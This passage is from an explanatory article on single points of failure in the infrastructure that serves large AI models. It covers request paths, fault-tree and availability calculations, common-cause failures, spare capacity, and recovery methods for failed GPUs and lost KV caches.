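# Single points of failure in the infrastructure that runs AI models, and their removal as a security measure

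## How a large AI model is served, and what counts as a single point of failure

A single point of failure (SPOF) is one part of a system whose failure or compromise can by itself cause a particular loss. It may be a machine, a program, a supplier, a password or a person. Examples are an office's only internet line and a key that opens a vault on its own. Engineers remove single points of failure by adding spares and dividing authority. They follow the no-SPOF principle, which is that no one part's failure or compromise may stop a service or defeat its protection.

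The principle matters for large AI models because most people use them over the internet, through services that a small number of companies run in data centres. A fault at the provider can cut off millions of users at once. The provider also holds users' conversations and the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are worth stealing or altering. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The systems between the user and the model determine where the single points of failure are.

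### The path of one request

Computing a model's answer, which engineers call inference, takes several components. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, lists a gateway, a queue, a scheduler, a model server and the chips underneath. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a similar layout at Microsoft. Three parts handle requests (an API gateway, an endpoint load balancer and an inference engine), and a further layer directs them. A public service also needs a network edge and a login check.

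When a user sends a question from a chat application, the application looks up the provider's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. It then opens an encrypted connection to the network edge, the provider's outermost machines, which typically also filter out attack traffic. The edge passes the request to the API gateway, which receives requests made through the provider's application programming interface (API), the format it sets for other programs to use. There the service checks the login by comparing the key or token sent with the request against its account records, or by verifying a signature on it. According to Red Hat, the gateway also limits how many requests come in and routes each one onward.

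The load balancer then picks an engine. In Microsoft's system, it checks free chip capacity and uses health probes, which automatically test whether an engine can still respond. It also groups requests into batches, because the chips that run the model carry out many calculations in parallel and would sit partly idle if they took one request at a time. These chips are called accelerators and are most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Red Hat points out that batching makes each request wait a little for others to arrive.

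The inference engine is the software that loads a model and computes its answers. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases of this work. In the first, prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token, which is a word or part of a word. In the second, decode, it produces one token per step, each depending on everything before it. The engine stores intermediate results in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat earlier calculations at every step. The tokens travel back to the user through the same layers, often one by one as the engine produces them.

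When an engine starts, it reads the weights from storage into GPU memory. After that, ordinary requests do not use the storage. If the storage fails, running engines keep answering requests, but no new engine can start from it.

The systems described so far form the data plane, which carries and answers requests. The control plane configures, schedules and directs those systems. At Microsoft, it manages the settings of each model, traffic routing, load-balancing policies and engine deployment. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program that places software on machines and restarts it when it stops, manages the GPU clusters. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces both terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. AWS concludes that control planes are statistically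 more likely to fail than data planes because they contain more workflows, business logic and databases.

An engine that has already loaded its model can usually keep answering requests while the control plane is down. But the provider cannot make changes, such as replacing an engine that crashes or adding engines when traffic rises, so an outage that users barely notice in the first ten minutes may become serious in the second hour.

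### Replicas, failover and failure domains

Operators usually protect against a component's failure by running a replica, another copy that can do the same work. A replica helps only if work reaches it when the original stops. Moving work from a failed component to a working one is called failover. The *failover* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as the capability to switch automatically, typically without human intervention or warning.

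*Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's main database, in which one primary server accepts every change to the data and nearly 50 replicas, spread over several regions, only answer queries. If a replica fails, traffic goes to the others, but there is only one primary, which Zhang calls a single point of failure. To reduce the risk, OpenAI's engineers moved as many queries as they could to the replicas, so that most critical requests would still succeed with the primary down. They also keep a hot standby, a continuously synchronised copy that can take over as the primary.

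With the first measure, users could still read data if the primary failed, but they couldn't change it. The second measure shortens the outage. The primary still matters, because nothing can be written during the switch and the arrangement depends on the switch working under heavy load.

Failover also depends on detecting the failure, which is harder when an inference engine fails without crashing. Liu and colleagues catalogued 929 bugs in five inference engines. More than 35% caused symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a hang, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), which summarises their work. A health probe that checks only whether the program is running will pass an engine that returns nonsense, so the spare stays idle while users receive bad output.

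A spare protects against a fault only if it sits outside that fault's failure domain, the set of components that the fault can take down together. Google Cloud's examples of failure domains are a single virtual machine, a zone, and a region, which is a geographic area made up of several zones. Inside a cluster the domains are smaller, and Cao and colleagues list them by layer. An overheating GPU stops the model replica running on it. A crash or power fault in the host machine stops every GPU in that machine and every replica there. Two replicas on separate GPUs in one machine therefore protect against the first fault but not the second. Even replicas in different buildings can share a dependency, such as a configuration file, which exposes them to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components.

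### Why a spare model costs more than a spare web server

An ordinary web server is a small program that starts in seconds on almost any machine. It stores little between requests because the lasting data is kept in a separate database. A provider can therefore run a few spare copies at modest cost. Large models differ in several ways, each of which makes a spare copy harder to obtain.

The most basic constraint is size. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a thousand gigabytes, while one accelerator holds a few hundred at most. The engine therefore has to split the model over several GPUs, which exchange partial results at every step. Cao and colleagues treat such a group as one unit, since the failure of any one GPU disables the whole group. Spreading a replica of a large model over more chips thus adds more ways for it to stop. The remaining chips cannot simply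 take over the work of a failed one. *FailSafe* (2025), which presents a system for serving models through hardware failures, explains that it is difficult to share computation and memory evenly when a model runs on seven GPUs instead of eight.

Starting a replacement also takes time. According to Red Hat, loading a large model into GPU memory takes several seconds or even minutes, depending on model size and storage speed. Providers can avoid the wait by keeping warm replicas, which are copies that have already loaded the model, but these occupy expensive chips even when idle.

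Those chips are often the scarcest part of the system. Ranganathan and colleagues report that restarting machines and shifting work to healthy ones shortened recovery at Microsoft, but that spare GPU capacity remained the limiting factor. Without spare capacity, moving work from a failed group to the others delays everyone's requests. If a quarter of the model's replicas fail, each remaining replica must take on a third more work, so a service that normally runs close to its limit can't absorb the failure, no matter how many replicas it has.

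A replica also holds state that builds up during a conversation. This state, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up a large share of GPU memory. When a replica fails, its cache is lost, and another replica has to recompute it unless the provider has saved a copy. Moving a user who is forty pages into a conversation therefore takes more computation than moving a web server's user to another copy, even if the text itself is safe.

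### Availability and security

Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on the type of loss in question, which definitions tend to leave open or set too narrowly. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, applies the term to any hardware, software, vendor or service which, "if compromised or disrupted, could disrupt critical operations". This definition usefully includes compromise as a cause, but the only loss it covers is disruption. It therefore excludes the quiet theft of a model's weights, in which the provider loses what may be its most valuable asset while the service runs normally.

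Information security has a standard way of separating these losses. NIST's *information security*, a glossary entry that takes its wording from US statute, names three aims:

- Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see information. For an AI provider this covers the weights and the users' conversations.
- Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. An attacker who alters the weights, or the filter that blocks dangerous answers, violates it.
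- Availability means timely and reliable access, so that users get their answers.

An availability SPOF is an element whose loss alone stops the service. A security SPOF is an element whose compromise alone gives an attacker the protected asset or control over it, and so defeats confidentiality or integrity. (Availability is formally one of the three security aims, and attackers do shut services down, but the separation is worth keeping because the remedies differ.)

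If a provider keeps its user accounts in one database with no standby, nobody can log in when that database fails, even if every GPU is working. The database is an availability SPOF, but its failure does not expose the weights. An administrator's credential that can read the weights from storage is a security SPOF for their confidentiality if no other control would stop an attacker who stole it. If the administrator loses the credential, a colleague can issue another, and the service keeps running in the meantime.

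The credential in that example is a single point of failure largely because no further control is in place. If two people must approve each download, or if the network limits how much data can leave, the same credential may be only one of several obstacles to an attacker. Any assessment of a credential therefore has to include the other controls around it.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers, distinguishes security from reliability by the presence of an adversary. According to a passage quoted in *Reliability, Security, and AI risk*, a set of forum notes on the book, the main reliability risks are non-malicious, such as a bad update or a broken device, while security risks come from people who are trying to make things go wrong. Replicas work well against accidents because two separate machines seldom break by chance in the same hour. But if ten gateways accept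 the same administrator's credential, an attacker who steals it can get into all ten, so the remedy has to limit what a stolen credential or key can open. In one such measure from the book, each location has its own root encryption keys, so that keys stolen at one site do not decrypt the data at another.

The table gives one possible SPOF of each kind for every stage of the request path, assuming the provider has taken no further precautions at that stage.

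| Stage | Possible availability SPOF | Possible security SPOF |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | The only domain-name supplier: if it fails, applications cannot find the service | The account that controls the domain name: a thief can direct users to a false site |
| API gateway | The only gateway instance: if it stops, no request gets in | The gateway program, which handles prompts in readable form: an intruder there can read them all |
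| Login check | The only account database: if it fails, nobody can log in | The key that signs login tokens: a thief can pose as any user |
| Load balancer | The only load balancer: healthy engines receive no work | The credential for editing routes: a thief can divert conversations to another server |
| Inference engine | The only running engine for a model: if it crashes, that model is unavailable | The software package that every engine runs: one hidden change can alter every answer |
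| Accelerators | Any one GPU in the group that holds the only running copy of the model | Full control of the host machine: an intruder may be able to copy weights from memory |
| Stored weights | The only store: running engines continue, but no replacement can start | A credential that can read the store: a thief obtains the complete model |
| Control plane | The only scheduler: the provider cannot replace failed engines | An administrator's credential for deployments: a thief can substitute a model or switch off its filters |

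The control plane has the widest reach. Someone who breaks into one gateway sees the requests that pass through it, whereas a command from the control plane can reconfigure every gateway, load balancer and engine in the service. Running three copies of the control plane protects the provider against the loss of one, but not against a valid command sent from a stolen account, because any of the three will carry it out.

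## Finding single points of failure and calculating what a spare is worth

A large AI service depends on thousands of machines, programs and network links, so its engineers cannot find all its single points of failure by looking over a diagram. Fault tree analysis lets them search systematically, starting from a loss and working backwards to the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. The method grew out of US missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains it for NASA's engineers.

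### From a dependency graph to a list of cut sets

The search begins with a dependency graph, a drawing in which arrows connect each component to the things it needs. Take a small service with one login database and two model servers, each of which can carry all the traffic. Every request needs the database and either one of the servers. (The example leaves out the gateway and the load balancer to keep the arithmetic short.)

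The arrows alone do not show whether a request needs all of these components or only some of them, so the engineer turns the graph into a fault tree. At the top stands the loss under study, known as the top event. Here it is "a user with a valid account cannot get an answer". Below it the engineer writes the immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at failures that need no further breakdown. Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any one of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. If D stands for a failure of the database, and M1 and M2 for failures of the two model servers, the tree is:

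Service fails = D OR (M1 AND M2)

A cut set is any group of failures that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every member is necessary. The minimal cut sets here are {D} and {M1, M2}. Losing the database and one server also stops the service, but {D, M1} is not minimal because losing the database alone is enough. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so the login database is the only availability SPOF in this tree.

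A more detailed tree may reveal others. Suppose both model servers reach the network through one switch, S. Users then lose a server if its own engine fails (E1 or E2) or if the switch fails, and the tree becomes:

Service fails = D OR ((E1 OR S) AND (E2 OR S)) = D OR S OR (E1 AND E2)

The switch is now a cut set by itself. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise engineers to break a system down further whenever they cannot show that one failure is independent of the others, for example because two parts share a power supply. They also warn that a fault tree covers only faults that its analyst considers realistic and that lead to its particular top event. So an engineer studying how an outsider could copy the model weights has to draw a separate tree.

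A spare may also protect against only some of the ways a component can fail. The NASA handbook illustrates this with two amplifiers connected in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures, the amplifier stops passing current and the other keeps working. In 5%, it short-circuits and disables the whole system, and the analysts cautiously assume the same of the remaining 5%. The chance that one amplifier's failure stops the system is therefore about 2 in 10,000. The chance that both amplifiers independently stop passing current is less than one in a million, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that the second amplifier cannot protect against and can itself cause. A model server could cause a similar failure by writing damaged data into a cache it shares with its spare.

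Real services are too large to draw the tree by hand. *Check before You Change*, by Zhai, Chen and colleagues, describes CloudCanary, a program that builds the tree from automatically collected records of network paths and software calls and lists the minimal cut sets. Listing these sets is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. INDaaS, an earlier auditing system proposed in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014), took about 35 hours to analyse a service with 30,528 components.

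That is too slow for a service that changes every few hours. Zhai and colleagues cite a figure from Google of 58 network updates a week, and they show how a routine update can create a single point of failure. In their example, two copies of a storage database rely on two core switches until a routing change moves traffic from one switch to the other. Both copies are still running, but if the remaining switch fails, both are cut off. CloudCanary reuses its earlier results and analyses only the part of the tree that an update has changed, so it was able to check a service with more than a million components in under eight minutes.

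### Calculating availability

The list of cut sets shows where a spare is missing, and availability calculations estimate how much adding one would help. Availability is the share of time a component works. A component with 99.9% availability is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or almost nine hours.

Components are in series when the service needs all of them. If they fail independently, the engineer multiplies their availabilities:

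A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Five components in series, each available 99.9% of the time, have a combined availability of 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, roughly five times the downtime of one component.

Replicas are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The service is then down only when all of them are, so the engineer multiplies the unavailabilities and subtracts the result from one:

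A = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aₙ)

Two model servers that are each available 99% of the time have a combined availability of 1 − 0.01², or 99.99%. One server alone would be down for about 88 hours a year, and the pair for about 53 minutes.

The small service combines both patterns. If its login database has an availability of 99.9% and each model server 99%, the whole service is down for about 9.6 hours a year, and the database causes nearly nine of those hours. Adding a third model server would save about 52 minutes. Adding a second, independent database with automatic failover would save more than eight and a half hours, even though the database is ten times as reliable as either model server. A spare is usually worth most in a cut set that has only one member.

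These results depend on the accuracy of the availabilities used to calculate them. For model servers, the best recent evidence comes from *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026), which reports 18 weeks of failures on a cluster of 918 GPUs at the chip maker NVIDIA. The cluster ran about 150 replicas at a time and had 5,762 restarts, or about one per replica every three days. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. Recovery took 2,967 GPU-hours in all, about 0.1% of the cluster's GPU time if every chip was in service throughout. That would put a replica's availability near 99.9%, but the count leaves out replicas that crashed repeatedly without recovering, so the true figure is probably lower.

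Figures for whole cloud services are harder to compare because, as *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out, cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas public agencies assess cars. Independent counts of outages are a reason for caution about promises of high availability. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) collected public reports of 597 outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. On average, 25 of the 32 services fell short of 99.9% availability a year, and the real number may be higher because providers do not report every outage. These services already had spares at many levels, so the parallel formula must leave something out.

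### Failures that hit both replicas

The formula multiplies the replicas' unavailabilities, which is correct only if one replica's failure has no bearing on the other's. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say became the de facto choice because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, considers it. The model divides each replica's unavailability, Q, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every replica at once, and the rest comes from independent faults. The unavailability of a pair is then approximately:

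U = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1% and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, so the pair is down about 0.108% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the failures were independent. The table applies the same calculation to a few alternatives.

| Replicas, each unavailable 1% of the time | β | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 88 hours |
| Two, fully independent | 0 | 53 minutes |
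| Two | 0.1 | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 0.1 | 8.8 hours |
| Two | 0.05 | 5.2 hours |

A third replica barely helps, because no number of replicas can bring the total below βQ. Halving β, the share of failures with a common cause, cuts downtime by more than four hours without any new hardware. The β of 0.1 used here is only an illustration, and an operator has to estimate the real value from records of failures that hit several replicas together.

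Running identical software on every replica raises β because every copy contains the same bugs. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the mechanical equivalent, a set of identical valves that one manufacturing defect can disable together, and they treat any cut set made up of identical parts as a warning. Replicas of a model server closely fit that description. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) used a testing tool called GRIEF to send many combinations of simultaneous requests to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines, and found availability failures in both. All of the requests were valid and used documented features. If ordinary traffic can stop one replica, similar traffic can stop another that runs the same engine. Failover may make this more likely, since some systems resend the requests interrupted by a crash to a healthy replica.

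NVIDIA's records also suggest that software deserves more attention than hardware. In at least 4,443 of the 5,762 restarts, the engine stopped while its GPUs apparently stayed healthy. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues do not report how often several replicas failed together, so β can't be estimated from their data. But most of the failures occurred in software, where replicas tend to be exact copies.

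Shared configuration and shared maintenance schedules also raise β. Cao and colleagues list planned reboots among the causes of losing a whole machine, and an operator who reboots both machines in the same hour has no spare during that hour. Security certificates issued on the same day also expire on the same day. Software upgrades combine several of these problems. Gunawi and colleagues rank upgrades among the most common causes of outages and describe some that passed offline tests but failed on the full system.

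Operators can lower β by updating one replica at a time, waiting between steps, and keeping the previous version running on part of the fleet. Running two different engines would lower it further, since a bug in one is less likely to exist in the other. But the operator would then have to tune, patch and test both, and the same model may give slightly different answers on each. These calculations don't account for attackers, who can choose to target every replica at once.

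### How much spare capacity a service needs

The parallel formula also assumes that the surviving replica can do all the work. If the service needs both replicas at the busiest hour, they are in series during that hour, and two 99% replicas give only 98% availability.

N is the number of units that peak load requires. An N+1 design has one more unit, and a 2N design has a complete second set. If peak load requires four replicas, N+1 means five and 2N means eight. At peak, each replica can run at no more than 80% of its capacity under N+1, because four must be able to take over the fifth's share, and at no more than 50% under 2N.

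One spare makes a large difference when N is small. Four independent replicas at 99% each are all working only 96.1% of the time, so without a spare the service would be short of peak capacity for about 345 hours a year. With five replicas, the chance that at least four are working is A⁵ + 5A⁴(1 − A), or 99.9%, which cuts the shortfall to under nine hours a year. One spare protects a larger fleet less well. A service that needs 20 replicas and has 21 would be short for about 160 hours a year, because two or more are more likely to be down at once.

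A 2N design costs much more, but if each set is in its own failure domain, the service can survive losing an entire set, for example when the power fails in one of two rooms.

The operator also has to decide what the spares do while nothing is wrong. In an active-active arrangement, every unit handles traffic all the time, so the operator soon notices if one stops working. But traffic can grow until the other units couldn't take over a failed unit's share, and the service loses its redundancy without any component failing. A standby unit handles no traffic until the main one fails, so its capacity is free when needed, but it may have broken weeks earlier without anyone noticing. It also takes time to start unless it is a warm replica.

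In an experiment at NVIDIA, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues ran two replicas of a large model, GLM-5.2, with no spare capacity, so one replica could not sustain the load alone. They then shut one down. An ordinary restart took 148 seconds, even with the model's files already cached. During that time, the median wait for the first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20, and six requests failed. The remaining replica's KV cache had room for 55 conversations of the length tested and took about 110 seconds to fill, after which new requests had to queue.

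A fast enough recovery can therefore replace some spare capacity. The same test included a standby called a shadow engine, a second copy of the engine program that sits on the same GPUs and shares the loaded weights. It took over in 5.8 seconds, well before the other replica filled up, and only one request failed. The shadow engine reduced the space for conversations by 9%, though it needs far less hardware than a separate replica with its own GPUs. But it cannot help if a GPU it shares with the main engine fails, or if the host machine does, so an operator still needs separate replicas.

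### Testing the map with deliberate failures

A fault tree records how engineers expect the service to fail, and they can check the tree by causing failures on purpose, which is called fault injection. In a failover drill, operators shut down a working component and time how long its spare takes to replace it.

They usually judge the result against two targets. The recovery-time objective is the longest interruption they will accept. The recovery-point objective is the most recent data they will accept losing, measured in time. If a login database has a recovery-point objective of five minutes, its standby may lack the last five minutes of changes. These could include a customer's new password or, more seriously, the cancellation of a stolen key. A model server failure puts less data at risk, because the weights do not change while the model is in use and a replacement can recompute the KV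 cache. For the two-replica service in NVIDIA's experiment, a sensible recovery-time objective would be well under 110 seconds.

Recent studies of model serving use fault injection in much the same way. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues killed every process belonging to an engine and measured the time until its replacement was ready for traffic. *FailSafe* simulated a cluster of 64 GPUs in which each failure disabled one random GPU, with the timing taken from Google Cloud availability records. Both tests help compare recovery methods, but they involve components that stop completely, which is the easiest kind of failure to detect.

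Other experiments look at faults that leave the server running. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that can insert an error at any point in a model's calculations and at any moment while the model produces an answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into individual GPU instructions. It studies errors that the system detects but cannot correct, and silent data corruption, in which the calculation finishes with a wrong result and no warning. A drill that kills a server does not test for silent corruption, and a simple health probe would also miss it.

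After studying 597 outages, Gunawi and colleagues concluded that avoiding single points of failure requires not only redundant components but also complete failure detection, flawless failover code and working backups. They found outages in which each of these last three had gone wrong. One service monitored surges in read and write requests but not in login requests, so it missed a surge in logins. In other outages, the failover code did not start the backup generators or could not switch to a backup network switch.

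The effect of unreliable failover is easy to calculate. Suppose a main server and its standby are each unavailable 1% of the time, and the switch between them works with probability c. If a failed switch leaves users without service until the main server returns, the pair's unavailability is:

U = Q × ((1 − c) + cQ)

With c at 0.9, this comes to 0.109%, so a failover that fails one time in ten reduces the benefit of a spare about as much as a β of 0.1 does.

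Drills are the main way to estimate c, but they provide limited evidence. If failover failed 22% of the time, a team that ran one drill a month would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all twelve in a year. A drill at four in the morning does not show that the remaining replicas could carry the afternoon peak, and shutting down one replica does not test a fault that would disable both. A pass also applies only to the system as it was that day. After a change like the rerouting in Zhai and colleagues' example, the operators would have to audit the dependencies and run the drill again.

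## Failures inside the model server

One failed accelerator can stop the whole group of accelerators that runs a model replica. How much users lose depends on how the engine divided the model among them and what they held in memory.

### Why one failed chip can stop eight

Engines commonly divide a large model by tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across all the chips in the group. The attention part of a layer, where the tokens of a text exchange information, consists of units called heads that different chips can compute separately. The feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own, uses large grids of weights that the engine can cut into strips. With eight GPUs, each one computes about an eighth of the heads and an eighth of the strips. The GPUs then add up their partial results over fast links before they go on, usually twice per layer, which comes to 160 exchanges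 for every step of an answer in an 80-layer model.

If one of the eight GPUs stops, the other seven wait for a partial result that never arrives. They can't compute it because they don't hold the stopped GPU's weights. Qian, Liu and colleagues explain in *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) that the standard communication libraries fix the list of participating chips when the engine starts, and removing one often means restarting everything.

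If each chip fails with probability p in a given period, and the failures are independent, all eight survive with probability (1 − p)⁸. The group therefore fails with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

The group fails 0.8% of the time when p is 0.1% and 7.7% of the time when p is 1%. Larger groups fail more often. *FailSafe* points out that manufacturers now link up to 72 GPUs this closely. A model spread over all 72 would fail about 7% of the time when p is 0.1%.

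When one GPU in an eight-GPU server fails, seven still work, but common engines split a model only over one, two, four or eight. The engine falls back to four GPUs and leaves three idle, or stops if the model doesn't fit on four. An uneven split over seven is possible but slow. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has eight key-value heads (the heads whose results go into the KV cache). One of the seven GPUs has to process two of them, and since the others wait for it, attention can take twice as long.

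Mixture-of-experts models can be divided more loosely. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so an engine can place different experts on different GPUs. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) presents a system that confines a failure in such a model to the worker where it happened. The system shortened the resulting stalls by up to 160 to 213 times compared with existing frameworks, with no loss of throughput in normal operation.

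### What is lost with the group

A restarted engine can reload the weights from the provider's copy in storage, but it also has to repeat its other start-up work, which includes connecting the GPUs to each other, tuning its programs to the hardware and recording sequences of GPU operations to replay later. This work can take longer than loading the weights. When Saereesitthipitak and colleagues started a standby engine on GPUs that were already serving users, recording these sequences accounted for 94 of the 157 seconds the engine needed to start.

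The KV cache has no other copy unless the operator has arranged one. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Each key-value head stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128, and each number normally takes 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB, or roughly 4 GB on each of eight GPUs. Some models need much less. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues use 64 KiB per token, a fifth as much, in one of their examples.

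When one of eight GPUs fails, an eighth of every conversation's cache disappears, and the engine can't continue any of the conversations until it has restored the lost part. Recomputing the cache of a long conversation is slow. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 20 minutes to process a million tokens with a 405-billion-weight model on eight H100 GPUs.

Researchers disagree about whether the lost cache or the lost capacity does more harm. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues argue that capacity matters more, because an engine can typically replay an interrupted request within seconds. A simulation by Cao and colleagues partly supports them. When one of four replicas failed, the average wait for a first token rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds, and 97.3% of the requests in the affected period had never been on the failed replica. Those requests were slow because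 the other three replicas had to take on its work. But the 2.7% of requests that were interrupted waited about 26 seconds on average. Which loss does more harm therefore depends on what users are doing. The operator should restore capacity first for short chats, but losing the cache may do more harm to an agent that has read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Three ways to recover

FailSafe keeps a tensor-parallel group running on the remaining GPUs after one fails. During normal operation it copies the KV cache to the host machine's ordinary memory, which survives a GPU fault. If one of eight GPUs fails, each of the other seven takes one of the eight key-value heads. All seven also receive a copy of the eighth head, and each computes it for only some of the requests, so no GPU has twice the work. A router sends each new request to the GPU with the least work waiting. The feed-forward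 weights are split into strips whose results can be added in any order, so each GPU keeps the strips it has and loads only a share of the missing ones.

The researchers tested the system on eight H100s with Llama-3.1-70B and a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral-8x22B. With seven GPUs working, it processed up to twice as many Llama tokens as the usual fallback to four GPUs, within the same limits on delay. Over a simulated series of failures and repairs, its throughput averaged 1.28 times that of the usual method for Llama and 1.71 times for Mixtral. Mixtral doesn't fit on four GPUs, so under the usual method a single GPU failure takes the whole machine out of service. Compared with a simple uneven split over seven GPUs, which is a stronger baseline, the system's Llama throughput was up to 1.28 times as high in prefill and up to 1.6 times as high in decode.

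Recomputing the cache and reloading the weights took 22 seconds. Restoring the cache from host memory cut this to 0.53 seconds, and loading only the missing weights cut it to 0.12 seconds. These times cover only restoring the data. The simulated series included ten seconds for each change of group size, so a real interruption could last much longer than 0.12 seconds. Because the backup is in the same machine as the GPUs, a power fault there erases the data in both.

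KevlarFlow, the system that Qian and colleagues built, is designed for the loss of a whole machine. It uses pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next machine. An ordinary pipeline stops if any machine in it fails. KevlarFlow makes use of the fact that a busy service runs several identical pipelines:

1. While it serves requests, each machine copies its part of the KV cache, block by block, into the GPU memory of a machine in another pipeline.
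2. When a machine fails, its neighbours find a healthy machine in another pipeline that holds the same layers.
3. They connect to that machine and form a new pipeline, and the borrowed machine then works for both pipelines.
4. Interrupted requests continue from the copied cache while a replacement machine starts in the background.

Qian and colleagues tested it on clusters of 8 and 16 machines, each with one A10 GPU, in four parts of the United States. The damaged pipeline resumed service after about 30 seconds on average, and copying the cache added 2.3% to 4% to the average response time. They call the faster recovery a 20-fold improvement, but the ten-minute recovery they compare it with comes from another paper. The improvement would be about sevenfold compared with the median of 3.5 minutes in NVIDIA's production data.

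Their most striking result, an average wait for the first token up to 379 times shorter, comes from a test in which the surviving pipeline could not keep up under the standard method, so its queue kept growing. Total response times improved by at most 3.1 times. The model had only eight billion weights and would fit on a single A10, so the tests do not show how well the method works for models that need eight large GPUs per machine.

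GhostServe, from Jayakody and colleagues, protects the cache with erasure coding instead of storing a complete second copy. This technique, borrowed from disk storage, keeps a small amount of extra data that a system can use to calculate missing pieces. The simplest version adds one bit, which is 0 if the original bits contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0 and 1, the extra bit is 0. If the middle bit is lost, the system knows from the extra bit that the original number of ones was even. The two remaining bits are both 1, so the missing bit must be 0. A piece of extra data like this, called a parity shard, can replace any one lost piece, and more complex codes with two parity shards can replace any two.

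GhostServe treats the cache on each of eight GPUs as one piece and normally keeps two parity shards in host memory. For the 33 GB conversation, the shards take up about 8 GB instead of 33 GB. The system processes a prompt in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. After each chunk, one GPU collects the pieces from the others, calculates the parity and sends it to host memory. The GPUs take turns doing this. After a failure, the restarted GPU recomputes the early part of its cache while the parity for the rest is arriving.

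The researchers compared GhostServe with recomputation and with full copies of the cache in host memory and on solid-state disks, using eight H200 GPUs. For a prompt of a million tokens, GhostServe added 9 seconds to prefill, while a full copy in host memory added 2.6 minutes. With Llama-3-70B and prompts of 64,000 tokens, restoring half the cache took under 5 seconds, compared with nearly 2 minutes from disk. The benefit was smaller in continuous serving, where the median response was 1.2 times as fast as with recomputation at a simulated failure rate of 15%. On groups of two GPUs, GhostServe had no advantage over a full copy.

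| | FailSafe | KevlarFlow | GhostServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory for a 33 GB conversation | 33 GB of ordinary memory in the same machine | 33 GB of GPU memory in other machines, released when space runs short | About 8 GB of ordinary memory in the same machine |
| Recovery time in its own tests | 0.12 seconds to restore weights and cache | About 30 seconds until the pipeline works again | Under 5 seconds to restore half the cache, once the GPU has rejoined |
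| Failures it does not cover | Loss of the machine; too few GPUs left to hold the model | Loss of every machine that holds the same layers; loss of a cache and its copy together | Loss of the machine; a GPU that cannot restart; loss of more than two GPUs' caches |

GhostServe's last limitation matters because most failures at NVIDIA left the GPUs healthy but forced the whole engine to restart. Such a restart normally clears the cache on all eight GPUs, and two parity shards can't replace eight lost pieces. A full copy could, if a separate program held it. NVIDIA's shadow engine is built for these restarts, but it does not preserve the cache. An operator who wants to protect both capacity and conversations therefore needs to combine methods.

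The location of the copy also matters. Cao and colleagues compared a full restart with a system that sends all of a replica's cache copies to one fixed neighbour. On eight replicas, recovery took 83.3 seconds with the restart and 82.8 with the copies, because the neighbour had to restore every interrupted conversation while serving its own users. Their own system, LUMEN, recovered in 29.9 seconds. It spreads the copies according to load and lets the recovering replica help by running a small model while it reloads. But its placement rule only prevents the replica serving a conversation from holding the copy, so if two replicas share a machine, as in this test, one power fault could destroy both a cache and its only copy.

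### What fails in production

These systems deal mainly with failures that stop a GPU, a machine or an engine. Ranganathan and colleagues provide evidence on how often such failures cause serious trouble. They studied 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Five engineers used written rules to sort the incidents into four categories. If an incident had several causes, they used the first one in its summary. The team then relabelled 31 incidents and chose the same category for about 90% of them.

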